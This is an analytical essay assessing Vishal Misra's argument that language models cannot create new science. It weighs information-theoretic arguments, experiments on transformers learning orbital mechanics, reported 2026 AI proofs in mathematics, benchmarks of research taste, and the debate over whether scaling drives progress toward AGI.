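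Pi's Kolmogorov complexity is low too. By a bound in Grünwald and Vitányi's *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2010), a program for the first million binary digits needs only about 30 bits on top of a fixed length. A million coin flips would need about a million. Grünwald and Vitányi also prove that the two measures nearly agree on average. For any source whose probabilities f a computer can calculate,

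0 ≤ Σ f(x)K(x) − H(X) ≤ K(f) + O(1)

Here K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of string x, H(X) is the entropy of the source, K(f) is the length of the shortest program for calculating f, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on the source. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), a page of online notes, has a short proof. The shortest programs form a code for the strings, and no code can have an average length below the entropy. A single decoding program plus a string's entry in the most efficient code is also a program for that string, so the string's shortest program cannot be much longer than that entry.

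Misra's best reply concerns K(f), the term that entropy leaves out. Entropy is calculated for a given source, but a scientist has to find the source, and if the source is the laws of nature, they belong to K(f). However, a model in training isn't given the source either. The cross-entropy loss is H(f) + D(f‖q), where D measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the true ones. Training cannot reduce H(f), so all improvement comes from reducing D, which reaches zero only when the model matches the source. A network that treated pi's digits as random would have a loss of 3.32 bits per digit, while one that calculated them would have no loss. The objective therefore rewards learning the program. Training may well fail to find it, but the cause would then be the search rather than the choice of Shannon's measure.

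Bayesian reasoning can even use Kolmogorov complexity as its prior. The universal distribution, m(x) = 2^(−K(x)), gives more probability to strings with shorter programs, and a reasoner who starts from it does not rule out any computable theory. If one theory's program is 20 bits longer than another's, its prior probability is about a million times smaller, and evidence that doubles its relative odds 20 times makes up the difference. No computer can calculate this prior, because no program can output the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. The same limit applies to any other method people might program, and Misra accepted on the podcast that nobody has a practical way of finding shortest programs.

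Both measures also ignore how much computation is required. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that, by either measure, a deterministic calculation cannot meaningfully add information. Yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned sophisticated strategies by playing games against itself. For anyone with limited computing power, working out the consequences of what is already known can be a discovery.

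### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

An experiment on planetary motion gives better support for Misra's distinction between outputs and mechanism. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for formulas that matched its answers.

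In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

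That comparison was somewhat unfair, because light and heavy planets follow the same orbits, so a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses, and the formula was still wrong. They found a related pattern in the board game Othello. Networks that had learned enough of the board to predict the next token, and so nearly always chose legal moves, tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

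In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford traced the orbit failure to design choices. The original model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens and had to learn from scratch which ones were neighbours. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the model learned to handle its own small errors. When their transformer was given 100 past positions, it encoded the shape of the ellipse, as in Johannes Kepler's description of orbits. When it was given only two, its internal values matched the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is enough to predict its next position using Newton's law.

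A transformer can therefore represent the mechanism as well as the outputs. But the experimenters knew the answer and chose the two-position window to suit it. The network did not output a law, and they had to look for the force inside it. The version that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured it, much as Misra would expect.

Misra's explanation is that deep learning stays on the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy, association. Suppose a barometer reads low on 30% of days, and it rains on 80% of those days and 10% of the others. Then P(rain | low) is 80%, and it rains on 31% of days overall. If someone pushed the needle down every day, it would still rain on 31% of days. Pearl writes this probability as P(rain | do(low)), where "do" marks an action. Nobody could calculate it from the weather records alone, because the records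 would look the same if low readings caused rain.

Language models learn from more than weather records. Their training text includes reports of experiments and explanations of what causes what, and a model connected to laboratory equipment could run its own experiments. But even causal reasoning would not be enough to produce a new framework. A system that had mastered Newtonian mechanics could answer questions on all three of Pearl's levels, including what would have happened if a rocket had not fired, without ever questioning the theory's assumption that time is absolute.

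### Where hypotheses come from

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reaches nearly the same conclusion as Misra but thinks models fall short at forming hypotheses. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning: deduction draws out the consequences of premises, induction generalises from many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising fact. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly mastering deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump to new axioms. He writes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions, and that a model might even notice that a constant speed of light conflicts with absolute time. But he doubts it could have come up with the equivalence principle, which Einstein reached by imagining a person falling from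 a roof and feeling no gravity.

This account conflicts with Misra's use of Kolmogorov complexity. Misra says Einstein found a shorter description of the evidence. Zahavy argues that the search for short descriptions cannot explain the discovery, because adding Vulcan to Newton's theory was an easier fix, and Einstein's route made the theory more complicated before it became simpler. If Zahavy is right, a machine built to look for shorter programs might have added Vulcan and kept Newton's theory.

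Zahavy's case for "structurally incapable" rests heavily on Einstein's account of his own thinking, which he said relied little on words. But how one physicist reached an idea does not show that there is no other way to reach it. Zahavy also accepts that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from two to five examples, already tests the logical part of abduction. The remaining part is physical simulation, which he suggests supplying with world models, systems that generate an environment in which an AI can act and see what happens. Misra also wants machines that can simulate, and told Casado that the simulator in a person's head is the kind of program he has in mind. Both proposals may be good engineering, but neither Misra nor Zahavy shows that simulation has to take place outside language, and Einstein's thought experiment about a falling man can be described in one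 sentence.

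## AI discoveries and the case for scaling

In March 2026 Misra thought that Donald Knuth, author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, had just confirmed his theory. Knuth had announced that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. When Casado asked on The a16z Show whether this was a sign of generality, Misra said no, and that "it validates what I've been talking about".

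### Claude's cycles

The problem concerns a grid of m³ points, each labelled by three numbers (i, j, k) from 0 to m − 1. Each step raises i, j or k by 1, with m − 1 wrapping round to 0, so there are 3m³ possible steps. The task is to divide all the steps among three closed tours that each visit every point exactly once. With m = 3 there are 27 points and 81 steps, and each tour uses 27 steps. Knuth had solved that case, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, but neither had a general rule.

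Knuth (2026), in *Claude's Cycles*, describes how Claude worked on the problem after Stappers gave it to the model. Claude tried simple formulas and then brute force. At its 15th attempt it sorted the points into layers according to s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m, so that every step leads from one layer to the next. Random search found solutions for particular values of m but no pattern, and Claude noted that it needed "pure math". It then looked again at one of those solutions and found that the right choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. Its 31st attempt, about an hour after the start, was a short program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers then tested the program and found that it worked for every odd m up to 101.

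Knuth supplied the proof, part of which explains why the rule needs m to be odd. On one stretch of the first tour, k goes up by 2 each time the tour comes back to layer 0. If m is 5, k takes every value, in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. If m were 6, k would repeat 0, 2, 4 and never reach the odd values. Knuth also proved that exactly 760 solutions of the same general type, including the one Claude found, work for all odd m.

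Misra told Casado that the models solved one odd number after another and then got stuck, and that Knuth had to "create the new sort of manifold" to reach the general solution. He compared this to Einstein looking at scattered evidence and seeing what would explain it. But Claude's program was already a rule for every odd m and lacked only a proof that it always works. Knuth called the result a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving".

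Claude did get stuck on even m. But within a week of Knuth's announcement, another of his correspondents, Ho Boon Suan, had working code for even m from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex, and GPT-5.4 Pro had written a 14-page proof that the code is correct. Ho did not edit the proof, and Knuth calls it "apparently flawless". Misra probably spoke before this, since he said Knuth's note was about two days old. The proof is still awkward for his reading, because if proving that a construction always works takes a new manifold, then a language model made one, and if it doesn't, then Knuth didn't make one either and the episode has little bearing on relativity.

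Misra's argument was stronger on memory. Stappers had told Claude to write down its results after every run, and Misra called this "hacking together plasticity", because the notes did a job that changing connections do in a brain. The method worked even though Claude's weights were frozen, which counts against the need for a new architecture. But Stappers had to keep reminding Claude to take the notes, and restarts after errors lost some of the results.

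### Old problems, and whether the ideas were new

Knuth's problem came out of a textbook exercise. Harder problems followed, beginning with one from 1946, when the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Square grids can contain many unit distances. In a large grid, most points have 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these into unit distances. With better choices of distance, the number of pairs at unit distance among n points grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any fixed ε above zero, the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this with an infinite family of arrangements that have at least n^(1+δ) unit distances,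 for some fixed δ above zero.

Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and described it as innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Will Sawin wrote that it wasn't obvious to any human why one switch in the argument works. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* quotes Fields Medalist Tim Gowers calling the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics", and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto saying that it was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. The article also describes the result as impressive, but not as a radical break with earlier progress.

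The disproof connected existing ideas in a new way, which Misra had said in 2025 that models could do. It is stronger evidence against Casado's suggestion, which Misra accepted, that a model will always repeat what nearly everybody has written. The Algorithmic Bridge notes that the consensus among mathematicians had favoured Erdős's conjecture. The training text presumably favoured it too, yet the model disproved it. Going against a consensus is easier in mathematics than in physics, because one correct counterexample disproves a conjecture however many people believed it.

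The second result is harder to classify. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Waves can pile up into a spike at one moment but soon spread out, and the conjecture says how much smoother they must be on average over a stretch of time than at the worst moment. It implies two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle round. Human mathematicians had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only in 2025. The models found their proof on 18 October 2026, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, existed the next day.

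The question and its links to the other conjectures came from people. Lean cannot determine whether the proof contains a new concept. A mathematician can introduce a new concept by defining it in terms of old ones. Évariste Galois changed algebra by studying groups of permutations, and a modern proof checker would accept his work without any new axioms. This is a problem for Misra's view that creating a new framework means rejecting old axioms. A proof can also be correct long before anyone knows how much its ideas matter. Galois died in 1832, and his main paper was not published until 1846.

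Anthropic's result of 2 December 2026 looks more like a new object than a new theory. An operator here is a rule that moves the points of a space with infinitely many dimensions while preserving sums and multiples. The invariant subspace problem is the question of whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, a space with well-behaved lengths and angles, maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero. A rotation in three dimensions maps its axis into itself. The shift, which turns the sequence (a, b, c, …) into (0, a, b, …), maps no line into itself, but it does map the set of sequences that start with 0 into itself.

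A Claude model built an operator on a Hilbert space that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes the operator as a stack of small shifting blocks. The auditors rebuilt the formal proof, ran it through three checkers and confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles, and shifts are among the most familiar operators. The paper is five pages long (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, 2026), which leaves little room for new machinery. The construction still was not easy to find, since people had been looking for an answer for decades.

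Another proof from the same weeks fits Misra's distinction better than any of these, because AI models settled a question stated in concepts that a human had supplied. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, as counterparts of P and NP, and conjectured that they differ. For a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate determinants of large tables quickly, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic, and OpenAI a few hours later, proved in November that no comparably fast method exists for permanents, which separates the two classes. Lance Fortnow, who has written a book on P versus NP, called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

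Also in November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. After that, it is hard to argue that language models can solve only easy or neglected problems. Misra never claimed this, but anyone who took "cannot create new science" to mean "cannot make important discoveries" should now abandon that belief.

### Choosing the problem

People posed every one of these questions and often chose which ones to give to a model. OpenAI found the unit distance result while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Thomas Bloom had put the conjecture on a list of his ten favourite Erdős problems a month earlier, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were trivial.

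Many mathematicians regard this as the larger part of their work. Lauren Williams of Harvard rejected the idea that mathematicians just "pull a conjecture from a box and try to prove it" in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). Bessis says in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the hard work is often making sense of existing results. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that machines now produce "a real but narrow part of mathematics", and that this part was only ever the residue of the work. Emily Riehl told Science Friday, apparently before the results of 2026, that nobody had seen AI come up with problem statements or "new mathematical universes to explore".

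The dates of Misra's essays suggest that he has not retreated to this position. If his emphasis has moved from discovery to choice, the shift began before the most impressive discoveries. Columbia University lists an essay of his from February 2026, three months before the unit distance result, called *AI Can Prove Theorems. It Can't Pick Which Ones Matter*. *A Proof Is a Long Multiplication* followed in May, and *After the Proof* and *The Verifier Bottleneck* in August.

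But choosing problems and creating frameworks are different abilities. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900 while trying to explain the light given off by hot bodies. This was already a standard problem, so he needed a new idea but not unusual taste in problems. A good thesis adviser may pick excellent problems for decades without changing the field's concepts. A model could acquire either ability without the other, so evidence about its taste in problems bears only partly on the relativity example.

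The limited evidence on taste favours Misra. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Wang (2026) reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would typically score within about five percentage points of 50%, so scores of 60% or slightly below half are not far from luck. 92 pairs are too few to show that taste is getting worse, but the results give no sign that it improves automatically as models get better at mathematics. Agreement with experts is also an odd measure of the taste needed to overturn what experts believe, and the humans scored well below 100% too.

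### Calculations in physics and the Einstein test

There is a similar gap in physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a well-defined answer. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The experimenters first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

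A calculation of this kind starts from a theory, as when someone uses Einstein's equations to work out how far Mercury's orbit should drift. Passing the Einstein test requires coming up with the equations, and before that, suspecting that Newton's need replacing. Success at such calculations is only weak evidence that a model could pass the test. It is still relevant, because Einstein had to do long calculations to find out which of his candidate theories worked, and a machine that does them in minutes for $3 can try many more candidates.

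The test that Misra and Demis Hassabis both favour is also hard to run fairly. It cannot be run on current models, because they were trained on thousands of accounts of relativity. A new model trained only on text from before relativity would have far less to learn from, and if it failed, nobody could tell whether it lacked the capacity for new concepts or just had too little training data to reason well. If it succeeded, a modern footnote or a misdated book in that data might have given the answer away.

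Asking today's models for the theory that comes after present-day physics would avoid both problems. But nobody yet knows what that theory is, so a model might pass this version of the test long before anyone could confirm it. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015.

### No plateau, but was it scale?

In October 2025 Misra expected progress to level off. The best argument for scaling is the poor record of such predictions. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that this didn't necessarily mean much for research, because Olympiad problems have known answers. The unit distance disproof came ten months after the Olympiad, and the local smoothing result five months after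 that.

OpenAI's account of the disproof offers a stronger argument for scaling. OpenAI says the proof came from "a new general-purpose reasoning model", with no special training for mathematics and no added machinery for searching through proof strategies. If so, the ability to do original mathematics came from general improvements in the models, without anyone having to identify a missing component and build it. Supporters of scaling can argue that the ability to create frameworks will come the same way, and that Misra has picked the latest in a series of things that models can't do yet.

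That extrapolates from a trend of models solving problems that somebody else has stated. Still, a reader told in 2024 that models could only recombine known ideas would probably not have guessed that recombination reached as far as the Riemann hypothesis. Misra needs to explain why it should stop just short of relativity.

Misra also argued in October 2025 that there are limits to how far language models can improve themselves. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) gives figures for part of this process. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, compared with 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

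These tasks are short, and the agents still fail more than half of them. Completing them also doesn't show that a model can decide which research is worth doing. The TASTE scores are directly relevant to that ability because the proposals in that study were for AI research. A laboratory full of fast workers who couldn't judge which research to pursue would improve more slowly than the completion rates suggest.

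Yet scaling today's models could lead to AGI through self-improvement, even if Misra is right that AGI needs a new architecture. The transformer was once a new architecture, and its designers made it largely from known parts. Translation systems already combined attention with step-by-step processing in 2014, and the 2017 transformer paper showed that a network could work without the step-by-step processing. If the next architecture is a similar recombination, a model that can only recombine might find it, even if no scaled-up version of that model would ever be AGI.

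Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and an author of the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the growth in capabilities in recent years has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computation. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of the computation used have typically been too high.

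Kaplan's account separates progress from scaling, which Misra treated as one. Progress did not flatten, so Misra's forecast that it would was wrong. But if scaling means adding parameters, data and computation to an unchanged design, it was not the main reason for the progress, and Misra's remark that "scale will not solve everything" holds up fairly well. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably partly because researchers need it to test new methods.

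Progress from reinforcement learning and written notes does not vindicate Misra's claim that models need a different kind of architecture, because better training methods for the same kind of network are not obviously a new architecture. If these methods do count as a change of architecture, the laboratories have already been making the change he asked for, and his disagreement with them is mostly about terminology. Otherwise, models have made a good deal of progress without that change.

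### Which AGI?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By that standard, the figures on research tasks are relevant evidence, and they suggest that AI systems fall short of AGI but are closing the gap quickly. Nothing in Misra's theory implies that they will stop short of it. Misra himself raised this kind of definition and compared a model's useful work to a car's running faster than a person. Even if such work isn't a measure of intelligence, it matters a great deal to people whose jobs a model could do.

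Matching top experts at virtually every cognitive task is a harder standard to meet. It includes picking research problems and occasionally replacing the concepts of a science. The little evidence available on AI picking research problems is poor, and there is no clear example of AI replacing a science's concepts.

By Misra's standard, neither the mathematics of 2026 nor the 49 correct calculations count as AGI. But almost every physicist who has ever lived would also fail the Einstein test, so a machine's failure would not show that it lacks the intelligence of an ordinary physicist. Misra could answer that he is comparing AI with humanity as a whole, which did produce Einstein. That comparison is reasonable, but humanity took more than two centuries after Newton to discover relativity, with thousands of people working on physics, and capable AI systems have been doing research for about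 a year.
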